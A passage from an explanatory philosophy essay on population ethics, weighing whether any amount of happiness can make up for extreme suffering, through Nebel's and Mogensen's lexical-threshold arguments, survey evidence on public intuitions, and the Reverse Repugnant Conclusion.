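Nebel, following Wlodek Rabinowicz, distinguishes giving tortured lives lexical priority from calling them infinitely bad. If a tortured life were worth minus infinity in the ordinary sense, a world with ten trillion victims would be exactly as bad as a world with one, since both totals would be minus infinity. When value is represented by pairs, every additional victim makes the world worse.

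### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A more technical objection relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, which is central to the modern theory of rational choice. Suppose we rank lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with different probabilities. If the ranking meets four conditions, we can assign each outcome a single real number so that the better lottery always has the higher probability-weighted average. The real numbers are Archimedean, so the objector concludes that a rational person must accept offsetting.

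Completeness requires that, for any two options, one is better or they are equally good. Transitivity requires that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Independence requires that mixing the same chance of some third outcome into two options never reverses their order. Continuity requires that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as getting B for certain.

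Let A be Clean, B be Empty and C be One Victim. Suppose a total utilitarian scores a tortured life at −2 × 10<sup>14</sup>, which brings the total for One Victim to −10<sup>14</sup>. They would judge a coin toss between Clean and One Victim exactly as good as Empty, as continuity requires. Someone who scores worlds by pairs can average each column in the same way. If the probability of Clean is *p*, the gamble has an average score of (1 − *p*, 10<sup>14</sup>). The gamble is worse than Empty whenever *p* is less than 1, because some chance of a victim remains, and better than Empty when *p* equals 1. No value of *p* makes the two equal, so continuity fails.

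The theorem applies only to rankings that meet all four conditions, so it can't refute a view whose holders reject one of them. Averaging by pairs meets all of them except continuity. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that we can still represent such rankings, using lists of numbers compared in lexical order instead of single numbers. The objector therefore needs a separate argument that rationality requires continuity. The most promising one starts from the gamble just described, because a holder who averages by pairs must prefer Empty to Clean even if the chance of a victim is one in a trillion. Whether holders can accept or avoid this result depends on how they should treat risk.

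### Choices left to the holder

Someone who accepts all this still has to decide whether the threshold applies to whole lives or to single experiences. Mogensen applies it to lives. A woman who endures a month of torture and then lives fifty happy years may have a life well worth living, so she can count as happy on his definition. Tomasik applies the threshold to the intensity of suffering, so the month counts against the world however happy her later years are. The choice matters for Clean, which has no terrible lives but might still contain minutes of extreme suffering. Cluster headaches, which many patients call the worst pain they have known, affect roughly one person in a thousand. A trillion people with bodies like ours would include about a billion sufferers, and if such pain lies beyond the threshold, Clean is worse than Empty too on Tomasik's view.

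A threshold for experiences also conflicts with choices that people make for themselves. Someone might accept an hour of agony in return for decades of happiness, and be better off for it without affecting anyone else. Ord points out that if the agony lies beyond the threshold, people who hold this view must still regard the trade as wrong. He considers this the main argument against every form of negative utilitarianism. Applying the threshold to whole lives instead avoids the problem, because happiness can still make up for agony within one life. But it means accepting agony in any number of lives, provided that each life is good enough overall.

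If experiences are what count, holders must then decide whether agony has to last a minimum time to cross the threshold. If intensity alone matters, a second of agony crosses it just as a year does, and perhaps a nanosecond does too. If the agony has to last, say, an hour, then preventing one hour-long attack takes priority over preventing a million five-minute attacks. Holders must also decide whether suffering far beyond the threshold is worse than suffering just beyond it. In the (*S*, *H*) system every tortured life counts the same, however bad it is. Replacing the count with a measure of severity would make the slightest easing of one victim's torment matter more than the happiness of everyone else. Every version also needs a threshold somewhere on the scale of suffering, and critics doubt that anyone can set it without being arbitrary.

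A lexical threshold view must also specify the number of victims, and someone who picks Mogensen's weaker version may end up with the stronger one anyway. Suppose the threshold is ten billion tortured lives, which no happy population can make up for, and that One Victim is at least as good as Empty. By separability, two copies of One Victim are at least as good as one, and so at least as good as Empty. If we keep adding copies until there are ten billion victims and 10<sup>22</sup> flourishing people, the result must still be at least as good as Empty, which contradicts the threshold. So One Victim is not at least as good as Empty, and if we can rank any two futures, it must be worse. The argument works for any number of victims and any happy population. Nebel, drawing on work by Karsten Klint Jensen, uses the same reasoning to show that if some number of excellent lives is better than any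 number of mediocre ones, then a single excellent life is too.

Nebel avoids the problem by giving up completeness, the assumption that for any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good. In his example, many of us think that neither of the Beatles albums *Revolver* and *Rubber Soul* is better, but they don't seem equally good either, because adding one more great song to *Revolver* wouldn't necessarily make it better than *Rubber Soul*. Some pairs of populations might be like this. Nebel calls his theory the lexical-threshold view, but his threshold is the size that a difference on the important dimension must reach before it outweighs any difference on the trivial one. Someone who holds Mogensen's weaker version could use this idea to say that ten billion tortured lives reach that size but one does not. One Victim would then be neither better nor worse than Empty, nor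 exactly as good.

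## Why think that no amount of happiness can make up for some suffering?

The most direct reason to believe in a threshold comes from a choice a person makes only for herself. This avoids complications in the Omelas story, such as the locked cellar and the guilty citizens.

### Living through everyone's lives

Imagine a chooser who makes no mistakes of logic and knows exactly what every possible experience feels like. She cares only about her own pleasure and suffering, each in proportion to how good or bad it feels. She will live through the lives of everyone in the outcome she picks, one after another. She can choose either an empty world or seventy years of the worst torture conceivable followed by any amount of bliss, even enough to last until the end of the universe. The torture would be something like being boiled alive while slowly suffocating, without the numbness or flashes of meaning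 that sometimes help people through pain.

People who use this thought experiment to defend a threshold expect her to refuse, because they would refuse themselves. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. I would refuse the torture, however much bliss came after it.
2. If I would refuse it, so would the idealised chooser.
3. If she is right to prefer one outcome to another, when she would live through everyone's experiences in each, then that outcome is morally better.
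4. So a world with the torture and the bliss is worse than a world with neither.

A total utilitarian who measures well-being by pleasure and suffering can hardly object to the link between her interests and morality, because she adds up the same pleasures and pains that he does. Others might object that she treats a whole population as one person, but this makes the offer more attractive, because she gets the bliss as well as the torture. The tortured being in One Victim gets nothing from the trillion flourishing lives around it. If even she would refuse, the case for adding that being to the world looks weak. If she would accept, that would prove much less, since someone could still object to making one being suffer for the happiness of others.

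The weak point is the inference from my refusal to the idealised chooser's. In One Victim, if each flourishing life lasted eighty years, her seventy years of torture would come with eighty trillion years of happiness, nearly six thousand times the age of the universe. I can picture being burnt, at least a little, but I can't picture eighty trillion years of anything. My refusal would feel just as firm if the offer were ten billion years or a number with a hundred zeros. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. In a 1992 study, people were willing to pay roughly the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. So I can't tell whether I refuse because no amount of bliss would be enough or because, unlike the idealised chooser, I have stopped noticing how much is on offer.

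Defenders reply that the case already removes the usual sources of error, since the trade is simple and the chooser is thinking only of herself. Critics who say that she would accept a trade the defenders refuse are claiming that the defenders are wrong about their own deepest preferences, which is a much stronger charge than misjudging a purchase. That is true, but people often misjudge how they would feel about things they haven't experienced, and nobody has experienced either the happiness or the suffering in this trade.

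Some people say that they would accept the offer without hesitation. Defenders of a threshold generally have little to say to them, and some admit that this is where the real disagreement lies. Other people's answers depend on how long the torture lasts. Someone might accept seventy minutes of it, hesitate over seventy years and refuse seventy billion. If the threshold depends only on how intense the suffering is, the length should make no difference. A person whose answer changes with the length seems to be weighing amounts of suffering against amounts of happiness, as a total utilitarian does. (Someone who applies the threshold to whole lives can take the length into account.)

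Even *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, which argues against thresholds, grants that it is intuitive to refuse extreme suffering no matter how much happiness is offered in return. It compares this to the way most of us would refuse to sell a loved one for any sum of money. The comparison doesn't help the defender of thresholds much, because loyalty and respect stop us from selling a loved one, while the idealised chooser is supposed to consider only how things feel.

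Critics also point out that refusing the offer has unwelcome implications. Suppose the chooser must take one of two packages. In the first, she endures the seventy years of torture and then lives a trillion happy human lives and a trillion happy pig lives. In the second, she endures an hour less of the torture and then lives a trillion human lives and a trillion pig lives filled with suffering just short of the threshold. If the threshold depends on intensity and every hour beyond it counts, she should take the second package. Most people would find that at least as hard to accept as the original offer. Defenders might answer that they are more confident about refusing bliss than about trading one kind of suffering for another. But as the argument about barely bad lives showed, anyone who accepts separability and lets happiness make up for milder suffering can't easily accept the first judgement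 without the second.

So the thought experiment gives people who would refuse a reason to doubt total utilitarianism. To show that they should believe in a threshold, its defenders would also have to show that its consequences are easier to accept than those of the alternatives.

### What people in agony report

Perhaps comfortable people are bad at imagining the torture. A man with cluster headaches describes the pain as somebody pushing a finger or a pencil into his eyeball and never stopping. During attacks, he has thought of jumping off his building. A patient with akathisia, an unbearable inner restlessness that some psychiatric drugs cause, compares it to being continually doused with petrol and set alight, and spends every waking hour trying to survive.

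Words work best when the speaker and the listener have had similar experiences, and few philosophers have experienced extreme suffering. Even people who have been in agony mostly remember that it was terrible but can't recall how it felt. The −10,000 I gave a tortured life earlier is therefore a comfortable person's guess, and the testimony is a good reason to suspect that such guesses understate how bad such a life is.

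It is harder to get from there to the claim that no number is low enough. Some defenders let the sufferer decide. On their view, suffering lies beyond the threshold if the person can't consent to it, however hard they try, and believes, even briefly, that no good could outweigh it. That person knows far better than anyone else how bad the pain is. But they are also comparing it with every possible happiness, and someone in agony is poorly placed to imagine happiness. People in the first weeks of a love affair sometimes feel that it would have been worth any amount of misery, and we don't treat that feeling as decisive either.

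Judgements made afterwards have the opposite problem. The man with cluster headaches goes on living partly because he knows that each bout will end and that the next may be three to five years away. This is some evidence that the years between make up for the attacks, but he may also be afraid of death or attached to people who need him, and he can't fully remember the pain when he isn't in it. We also don't hear from patients who killed themselves. The man doesn't have both the pain and the happiness clearly in view either during an attack or a year later, so defenders imagine a chooser who does, though we can't ask an imagined person what she would choose.

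Evolution might also explain why we weigh pain so heavily. A predator can end an animal's chances of reproducing in a few seconds, while a few seconds of pleasure could not improve those chances nearly as much. Natural selection would therefore favour animals that feared terrible harms more than they wanted great rewards, whether or not the harms mattered more morally.

Defenders answer that an intuition can be correct even if evolution produced it. They argue that evolution also gave us our concern for friends and family, and that after reflection we have kept part of that concern while rejecting the idea that distant strangers matter less. I think they are right that the evolutionary story doesn't refute the threshold, but they still need other evidence that this intuition is correct.

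Natural selection may also have shaped our feelings themselves, and not only our judgements of them, perhaps making our worst pains much more intense than our greatest pleasures. A total utilitarian could then agree that no pleasure we know comes close to making up for torture, but still expect that posthumans or sentient machines might have pleasures as intense as our worst pains. The testimony of human patients would be weak evidence about whether those pleasures could make up for such pains.

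### Creating suffering as part of a package

Defenders also compare two ways of accepting terrible suffering. In a tragic choice, we let some people suffer because that is the only way to spare others from something worse. Every moral theory faces such choices, and a threshold view sometimes requires us to accept extreme suffering to prevent more of it. In a package deal, we bring about new suffering, and the only justification is the happiness that comes with it.

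Total utilitarians would create a being who is boiled alive for a trillion years if that were the only way to also create enough happy beings to outweigh its suffering. They would regret the boiling but think the world was better overall. Many utilitarians who spend their careers trying to reduce suffering recoil from this example, and defenders of a lexical threshold think they should trust that reaction.

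Some of the recoil probably comes from imagining ourselves building the torture chamber. But Knutsson describes a case in which nobody builds one. People who spend money on bringing future people into existence would have to tell the victims of present cruelty that they could have helped them but thought it more important that new individuals exist. Many of us still find this excuse shameful.

I think the contrast is powerful because of who would be worse off if we refused. When we refuse to make a tragic choice, the people we could have spared suffer, and they can complain. When we turn down a package deal, the happy beings never exist, so none of them is deprived of anything. But if that is the explanation, it applies to mild suffering too. Suppose the package contained a trillion flourishing lives and one life slightly worse than not existing. Nobody could complain if we turned it down,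 yet someone who believes in a threshold thinks we should want it. So the contrast supports stricter kinds of negative utilitarianism at least as well as it supports a threshold. To defend a threshold in particular, a person has to explain why happiness that nobody would miss can make up for a barely bad life but not for a tortured one, and that explanation has to rely on how bad torture is.

### Who receives the compensation

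Offsetting suffering with happiness is harder to defend between lives than within one, because the person who suffers isn't the one who gets the happiness. Mayerfeld's asymmetry between happiness and suffering is often explained this way. *Compassionate Principlism*, a paper on medical ethics, takes the asymmetry to include two claims: that one person's happiness can't compensate for another's suffering, and that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. Its example, that we should feed a starving man before a fat one, supports only the second claim, since someone could agree and still think that enough happiness elsewhere would make up for the starving man's hunger.

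Vinding notes that many moral theories allow pleasure to "outweigh" or "cancel out" suffering, and says it isn't obvious in what sense this happens or what justifies it. Happiness elsewhere doesn't undo the pain, and no one experiences the total of the two. He says that those who rely on this idea should explain it but rarely do.

Derek Parfit gave part of a reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He separated the claim that benefits to one person can't compensate another from the claim that they can't morally outweigh the other's burdens. A total utilitarian can accept the first and reject the second. When she says that a trillion flourishing lives outweigh one tortured life, she means only that a world containing all of them is better than an empty one, not that the victim has received anything or that the pain has gone away.

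Without that distinction, the argument would rule out far too much. Giving one person a headache to save a million people from torture would not compensate that person, but nearly everyone thinks it would be an improvement. The philosopher John Taurek took the separateness of persons further than most. He argued in 1977 that when five people die, nobody suffers a loss five times as great as one death, and he concluded that the numbers shouldn't count in choosing whom to save. Few who believe in a threshold can accept this, since they want to say that ten trillion tortured lives are worse than one.

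Vinding is still right that people who believe in outweighing should say what justifies it. He adds that people with strongly suffering-focused views don't need such a justification, because they never claim that happiness outweighs anything. But people who hold a threshold view do claim this about toothaches and disappointing years. They have to explain how one person's joy can outweigh another's toothache, even though the person with the toothache gets no compensation, and why that explanation fails when the pain is severe enough.

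### What ordinary people say

Much of this debate depends on intuitions, and philosophers mostly consult their own. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus, Mogensen and colleagues (2022) surveyed members of the public. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and kept the 474 who passed attention checks.

Some participants imagined a world of 1,000 people in which everyone was either extremely happy, with experiences like falling in love, or extremely unhappy, with experiences like being tortured. They said what percentage of people would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than not, and on average answered 75.6 per cent. The other participants imagined a world in which everyone had both kinds of experience, and said what percentage of the time would have to be happy. They answered 75.0 per cent on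 average.

Comparing falling in love with torture is unbalanced, so a second experiment, with 356 participants, used a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable). Each participant considered one combination of mild or extreme happiness with mild or extreme suffering.

| Happiness and suffering compared | Average share who must be happy | Happy people per unhappy person |
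| --- | --- | --- |
| Falling in love and torture (first experiment) | 75.6% | 3.1 |
| Extreme happiness and extreme suffering | 72.0% | 2.6 |
| Mild happiness and extreme suffering | 82.0% | 4.5 |
| Mild happiness and mild suffering | 64.6% | 1.8 |
| Extreme happiness and mild suffering | 61.9% | 1.6 |

On average, then, participants gave suffering more weight than happiness, and demanded more happy people when the suffering was extreme. But they demanded far fewer than a threshold view requires. The average answer in the first experiment allows 244 of the 1,000 people to spend their lives in something like torture, whereas a person who believed in a threshold would have answered 100 per cent. Some participants may have given that answer, but given the average and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 17 percentage points, at most about a third can have done so, and the true share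 may be much lower.

Participants asked for the same proportion of happiness whether it had to make up for suffering in other people or in the same person's life. That is surprising if the lack of compensation between people matters as much as Mayerfeld and Vinding think. The researchers also asked whether participants would relive the worst day of their lives to relive the happiest. Those who were less willing demanded more happiness in the imagined world, but the correlation was only 0.11 (1 would be a perfect match). What people would refuse for themselves seems only weakly related to how they rank worlds, though a single question is a crude measure of either.

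Other evidence points more towards a threshold. Caviola and colleagues describe a 2001 pilot study by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, who asked 14 people whether they would press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain. In one version, pressing it would also give another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. In the other, it would give ten people a minute each. Everyone refused. Asked how much pleasure would change their minds, nobody who saw the first version gave a figure below 800 minutes, and all but one of those who saw the second said that no number of people would be enough. But the sample was tiny, and participants may have been following a rule against hurting people, since they were asked what they would do to somebody. Few people would think a minute of intense pain bad enough to cross a threshold anyway.

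People seem more cautious about acting than about judging. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a finding that people wanted roughly 100 happy people for every unhappy one before they would push a button to create a new world. That ratio still allows about one unhappy person in a hundred, which is ten trillion times the rate of torture in Vast.

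The wording of the questions may explain some of the asymmetry. David Reinstein of The Unjournal, which commissions expert evaluations of published research, reports that one evaluator, Stijn Bruers, suggested also asking what percentage of people must be unhappy for a world to be overall negative. If participants again said 75 per cent, they would be requiring a clear majority before calling a world either good or bad, and so treating happiness and suffering alike. Reinstein searched for later studies that built on this work and found none. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the 2022 result to the life ratings in the World Happiness Report and gets a negative total for humanity, but this calculation relies on the old data and does not test the result again.

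No such survey could establish a threshold on its own, even if most people answered 100 per cent. A world of 1,000 people doesn't test whether some larger amount of happiness would be enough, and if researchers raised the number to 10<sup>28</sup>, participants' answers might stop changing with it, as they did with the birds. A later experiment with 482 participants also gives reason to doubt how reliable such answers are. Caviola and colleagues described a world of 1,000 people living at −100 and another with the same people plus 1,000 more living at −90. On average, participants leaned towards the larger world, apparently because its average was higher, even though it contained twice as many people in something close to the worst suffering imaginable. Asking them to think carefully weakened the preference but didn't reverse it. Total utilitarians and believers in a threshold would both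 call that preference a mistake.

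## Can a threshold be derived from milder principles?

Since intuitions about torture and bliss are so hard to trust, a defender of the threshold might try to derive it from principles that are easier to judge. Mogensen gives such a proof in a paper whose *Journal of Philosophy* version appeared in 2024. He starts from five claims about which populations are better than others. Together they imply that happiness can't make up for torture, though this is not itself one of the claims. Mogensen uses the proof to ask which of the five we could give up, and what we would have to accept instead, rather than to argue for the conclusion.

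### Five principles

Three of the claims are the familiar structural principles of completeness, transitivity and separability. Write *X* ≽ *Y* for "*X* is at least as good as *Y*". Completeness is then *X* ≽ *Y* or *Y* ≽ *X* for any two populations, and transitivity takes us from *X* ≽ *Y* and *Y* ≽ *Z* to *X* ≽ *Z*. Separability, which lets us ignore people who exist either way, becomes:

*X* ≽ *Y* if and only if *X* + *Z* ≽ *Y* + *Z*.

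We can therefore add the same people to both sides of a comparison, or remove them from both, much as we can add the same number to both sides of an inequality.

The fourth claim, which I'll call the torture premise, compares terrible lives with barely bad ones. Imagine ten billion people in agony from birth to death. Now imagine a crowd of people with barely bad lives, who have slightly too much boredom and backache for the pleasures they get. The torture premise says that the ten billion are worse, however large the crowd. In symbols, there is some extremely negative level *L*<sub>tortured</sub> and some number *m* such that, for any barely bad level *L*<sub>lousy</sub> and every number *n*,

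*n*[*L*<sub>lousy</sub>] ≻ *m*[*L*<sub>tortured</sub>].

The fifth claim, the swamping premise, is that enough bad lives can outweigh any happy ones, even if each bad life is only barely bad. For any population *X*, any population *Y* of happy lives and any negative level *L*<sub>bad</sub>, there is some number *n* such that

*X* ≻ *X* + *Y* + *n*[*L*<sub>bad</sub>].

Suppose we add a trillion flourishing lives to the world, along with some barely bad ones. A few barely bad lives wouldn't make this worse than adding nobody, but according to the premise, enough of them would. Total utilitarians agree. If a flourishing life is worth +100 and a barely bad life −1, it takes just over 10<sup>14</sup> barely bad lives to outweigh the trillion flourishing ones. Mogensen expects many others to agree too, because they doubt that any lives are valuable enough to justify adding unlimited numbers of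 lives not worth living. He admits that they may be less confident if those lives are only just not worth living.

### From ten billion victims to one

The proof first shows that if ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of barely bad ones, then a single tortured life is also worse than any number of them. It uses the same copying method that turned the weaker threshold view into the stronger one.

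Suppose, for the sake of argument, that one tortured life is not worse than every number of barely bad lives. By completeness, there must then be some number of barely bad lives, say a million, that it is at least as good as:

[*L*<sub>tortured</sub>] ≽ 10<sup>6</sup>[*L*<sub>lousy</sub>].

By separability, we can add a tortured life to both sides:

2[*L*<sub>tortured</sub>] ≽ 10<sup>6</sup>[*L*<sub>lousy</sub>] + [*L*<sub>tortured</sub>].

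We can also go back to the original comparison and add a million barely bad lives to both sides:

10<sup>6</sup>[*L*<sub>lousy</sub>] + [*L*<sub>tortured</sub>] ≽ 2 × 10<sup>6</sup>[*L*<sub>lousy</sub>].

By transitivity, two tortured lives are at least as good as two million barely bad ones. Repeating these steps shows that ten billion tortured lives are at least as good as 10<sup>16</sup> barely bad ones. But according to the torture premise, ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of barely bad ones, so the supposition is false, and a single tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad lives.

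This is harder to believe than the torture premise itself. Many people who would put ten billion victims ahead of any number of bored people would hesitate to put one victim ahead of a quadrillion bored people. But anyone who accepts the torture premise and the three structural principles must put the one victim first.

### From one victim to the threshold

The rest of the proof takes three lines. Take any population *X* and any population *Y* of happy lives. By the swamping premise, some number *n* of barely bad lives is enough to make the addition of *Y* a change for the worse:

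*X* ≻ *X* + *Y* + *n*[*L*<sub>lousy</sub>].

One tortured life is worse than those *n* barely bad lives, and by separability it is still worse when *X* and *Y* are present on both sides:

*X* + *Y* + *n*[*L*<sub>lousy</sub>] ≻ *X* + *Y* + [*L*<sub>tortured</sub>].

By transitivity,

*X* ≻ *X* + *Y* + [*L*<sub>tortured</sub>].

This is the formula that defines the threshold view.

Let *X* be Empty and *Y* the trillion flourishing lives of Clean. Adding just over 10<sup>14</sup> barely bad lives to Clean makes it worse than Empty. Replacing all of those barely bad lives with one tortured life gives One Victim, which is worse still. A larger happy population would need more barely bad lives to outweigh it, about 10<sup>30</sup> for the flourishing lives in Vast, but one tortured life is worse than that many too. So a single life at the same level of suffering can outweigh any happy population,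 as the threshold view requires.

The five claims are consistent, since the (*S*, *H*) system, which ranks outcomes by tortured lives before anyone else's well-being, satisfies all of them. But the torture premise is less mild than the others, because it already gives extreme suffering priority over any amount of mild suffering. People who think that enough small harms can always exceed a large one will reject it, and the other four claims pose no problem for them. The proof puts more pressure on the many people who think that no number of slightly disappointing lives is as bad as billions of tortured ones, but that enough happiness can make up for torture. They have to reject one of the other four claims.

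The proof shows that if the torture premise is true of some level of suffering, no amount of happiness can make up for a life at that level, but it doesn't show where the threshold lies. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* points out that the Omelas child's misery, terrible as it is, is far milder than the worst suffering possible, and that people who believe in a threshold could set it at a much more severe level. Someone who doubts the torture premise for the Omelas child might accept it for a person burning alive for decades.

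### Accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion

Total utilitarians reject the torture premise. If a tortured life is worth −10,000, ten billion of them are worth −10<sup>14</sup>, so 10<sup>14</sup> + 1 lives worth −1 each are worse. Mulgan argues in *The Reverse Repugnant Conclusion* (2002) that this result is at least as hard to accept as Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a better, much larger one whose members have lives barely worth living.

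Some total utilitarians defend Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion by saying that we underrate lives barely worth living, which are perhaps as good as our own comfortable lives. Mulgan shows that this defence makes the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion harder to accept. If a comfortable modern life is barely worth living, a life that falls just short of being worth living may be only slightly worse. As Nebel spells out, the reverse conclusion then implies that enough people living slightly worse than most affluent Westerners would be worse than billions of people tortured for their entire lives. A total utilitarian could instead put the zero point lower, so that barely bad lives are quite wretched. The reverse conclusion is then easier to accept, but Parfit's is harder, because lives barely worth living are nearly as wretched.

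Mogensen notes that the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson say they can't see why the reverse conclusion is repugnant. Judging the torture premise also requires thinking about huge numbers, and people are no better at picturing a hundred trillion slightly bad lives than at picturing eighty trillion years of bliss. Mogensen suggests that his proof may itself be a reason to accept the reverse conclusion and judge total utilitarianism less harshly, because the alternative seems to have unacceptable implications for the value of human survival.

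The Center for Reducing Suffering objects that Mogensen repeatedly calls the implications of a threshold disturbing, but never uses that word for the implications of rejecting one. The objection has some force, because a total utilitarian forced to create either ten billion people in lifelong agony or 10<sup>15</sup> people with mildly disappointing lives would have to judge the agony better. Many people would find that at least as disturbing as the verdict that One Victim is worse than Empty.

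### Leaving some populations unranked

Mogensen can't take seriously giving up transitivity, and he thinks separability is nearly as compelling. Average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average well-being, violates separability because it makes the value of adding a person depend partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Parfit objected that research in Egyptology can't be relevant to whether we should have children. Giving up separability may also make little difference in practice. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that when enough people exist whom our choices can't affect, many views that violate separability agree with some view that adds up the value of each life.

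That leaves completeness, which Mogensen does think we could plausibly reject. The proof uses it only once, to get from "one tortured life is not worse than some number of barely bad ones" to "it is at least as good as that number of them". Without completeness, that step fails, because we might be unable to rank the two populations.

Dropping completeness changes very little. The other four claims still imply the weaker threshold view, which ranks Vast below Empty if the required number of victims is ten billion. One Victim is also either worse than Empty or impossible to rank against it. Suppose it were at least as good as Empty. By the swamping premise, Empty is better than Clean plus enough barely bad lives, so One Victim would be too. With Clean's population removed from both sides, one tortured life would be better than a crowd of barely bad ones. By the copying argument, ten billion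 tortured lives would then be better than ten billion such crowds, which contradicts the torture premise.

A more radical option is to reject both the torture premise and the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion tortured lives would then be neither worse than every number of barely bad lives nor better than any number of them. If adding a life not worth living always makes a population worse, this option also requires giving up completeness, the claim that every two populations can be ranked. If completeness held, the ten billion tortured lives would be at least as good as some number of barely bad lives, say a trillion. They would then be better than a trillion and one barely bad lives, which contradicts the claim that they are not better than any number.

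If we keep the swamping premise, this option still implies that a flourishing future with ten billion tortured lives is not at least as good as Empty. If it were, it would be better than the same future with enough barely bad lives in place of the tortured ones. The tortured lives would then be better than the barely bad ones, which we have ruled out. Mogensen concludes that it would be no worse for all sentient life to end at once than to continue into a future with that many victims, however numerous and blissful everyone else might be. This is weaker than saying that ending all sentient life would be better, but it won't satisfy people who are sure that such an ending would be a terrible loss.

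Incompleteness also creates problems. Suppose a planner choosing among futures on paper thinks that One Victim and Empty can't be ranked, and that improving One Victim slightly by adding a few more flourishing lives doesn't change this. She might swap the improved version for Empty, since Empty isn't worse, and then swap Empty for the original One Victim, since that isn't worse either. She ends up with a worse future than the one she started with. Nebel's own theory needs incompleteness, but he added in a footnote that since writing the chapter he had come to have serious doubts about whether incompleteness is possible.

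### Denying that barely bad lives can swamp happy ones

The remaining way to avoid the conclusion is to reject the swamping premise and say that some lives are so good that no number of barely bad lives could outweigh them. Mogensen shows that this matters well beyond the proof, because a huge share of the animals alive now may have barely bad lives. There are about ten thousand trillion ants, and a cod may produce a million young in her lifetime, nearly all of which die almost immediately. These young may experience little besides a painful death, but they may be barely conscious when they die, so their lives could be only just not worth living. If the swamping premise is true, the number of such lives could be enough to make the present world bad overall. Rejecting the premise lets an optimist say that no number of dying fish larvae outweighs the best human lives.

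This reassurance applies only to lives that are barely bad. Mogensen suspects that the lives of chickens raised for meat, even if not worth living, don't fall far below zero, but Sara Shields's score of −8 suggests they do.

On an Archimedean scale, the swamping premise is hard to deny. Lexical total utilitarianism avoids it by using the pairs of scores from Nebel's chapter, an idea he defended earlier in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics* (2015). The first score, *a*, covers what matters most in a life, such as autonomy or meaning, and the second, *b*, covers trivial pleasures and discomforts. The population with the higher *a* total is better, and the *b* totals only break ties.

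Nebel motivates the two scores with an example from the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart. One being has a million years of knowledge, love and pleasure. Another is like an oyster, barely conscious, with very slightly more pleasure than pain. If well-being is a single number and each year adds the same amount, a long enough oyster life is better than the million excellent years. McTaggart accepted this conclusion, but many people find it very hard to believe. With two scores, the oyster's pleasures count only towards *b*, so no amount of them can make its life better than the million excellent years.

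Now suppose a flourishing life scores (1, 50), a barely bad life (0, −1) and a tortured life (−100, 0). One flourishing life and 10<sup>30</sup> barely bad lives have a positive *a* total and so are better than Empty, which makes the swamping premise false. The torture premise is still true, because any number of tortured lives has a negative *a* total and barely bad lives always total zero. Lexical total utilitarianism therefore avoids the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion as well as Parfit's original one. It also undercuts many theorems that seem to rule out any satisfactory ranking of populations, because those theorems assume that well-being is a single number. *Some Possibilities in Population Axiology* (Thomas 2018) discusses how such theorems fall short.

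The view has the elitist implication that one person with a meaningful life could justify creating any number of people who would have been slightly better off not existing. Nebel avoids this extreme version by requiring a minimum margin on the important score. Thornley raises another problem in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*. Given a plausible assumption about how finely lives can differ, lexical views imply either that some good life is better than any number of slightly worse ones, or that a great many populations can't be ranked. But Thornley argues that views on which enough small goods always add up to a large one face an analogous dilemma, so this problem gives little reason to prefer them.

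### Whether the best lives could also make up for torture

With the scores above, a hundred and one flourishing lives would outweigh one tortured life, but only because the goods of a flourishing life and the horrors of a tortured one go into a single score. Rejecting the swamping premise doesn't require combining them that way.

Suppose we give each life three scores, for agony, for deep goods and for trivial goods and bads, and compare populations by agony first, then deep goods, then the rest. A single flourishing life would outweigh any number of barely bad ones, because none of these lives contains agony and deep goods count before discomforts. But no number of flourishing lives would outweigh a tortured one. This three-score view satisfies completeness, transitivity and separability, so someone can reject the swamping premise and still believe in a threshold.

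| View | Are some tortured lives worse than any number of barely bad ones? | Can enough barely bad lives outweigh any happy ones? | One Victim compared with Empty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total utilitarianism | No | Yes | Better |
| Threshold view with the pair (*S*, *H*) | Yes | Yes | Worse |
| Lexical total utilitarianism | Yes | No | Better |
| Three scores, agony first | Yes | No | Worse |

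Southan is therefore right to say only that, without the swamping premise, making up for tortured lives "may not be entirely out of the question". Whether it is possible depends on why agony and deep goods should share a score. Nebel leaves open what belongs in the important score, but his solution works only if horrible lives are negative on it. If the score covered only autonomy, friendship and achievement, a pig that never had much of any of them would score about zero even in agony, and its torment would count as trivial. Agony therefore has to count for its own sake. But then the score combines two very different things, and someone has to say how much friendship or achievement would make up for a year of burning. Believers in a threshold will say that no amount would. Lexical total utilitarianism shows that their view can be consistently rejected, but it doesn't show that the view is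 mistaken.

What counts toward the important score also affects which successors could make up for their victims. Tännsjö's starry sky is full of blissful robots. If their bliss is only a very long series of mild pleasures, it adds nothing to the important score, and one tortured robot among them would make the sky worse than an empty one. If they also have love, understanding and projects of their own, or if intense bliss is important in itself, a hundred and one of them might make up for that victim.

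## Can enough dust specks outweigh one person's torture?

The threshold view and lexical total utilitarianism disagree about whether happiness can make up for torture, but both rank some suffering as worse than any number of trivial harms. The best-known challenge to that ranking is Eliezer Yudkowsky's short blog post *Torture vs. Dust Specks* (2007), which asks readers to choose between two events, neither of which would happen to them. Either one person endures fifty years of torture "without hope or rest", or 3^^^3 people each get a speck of dust in the eye that irritates them for a fraction of a second before they blink it away. The specks have no side effects, such as car crashes.

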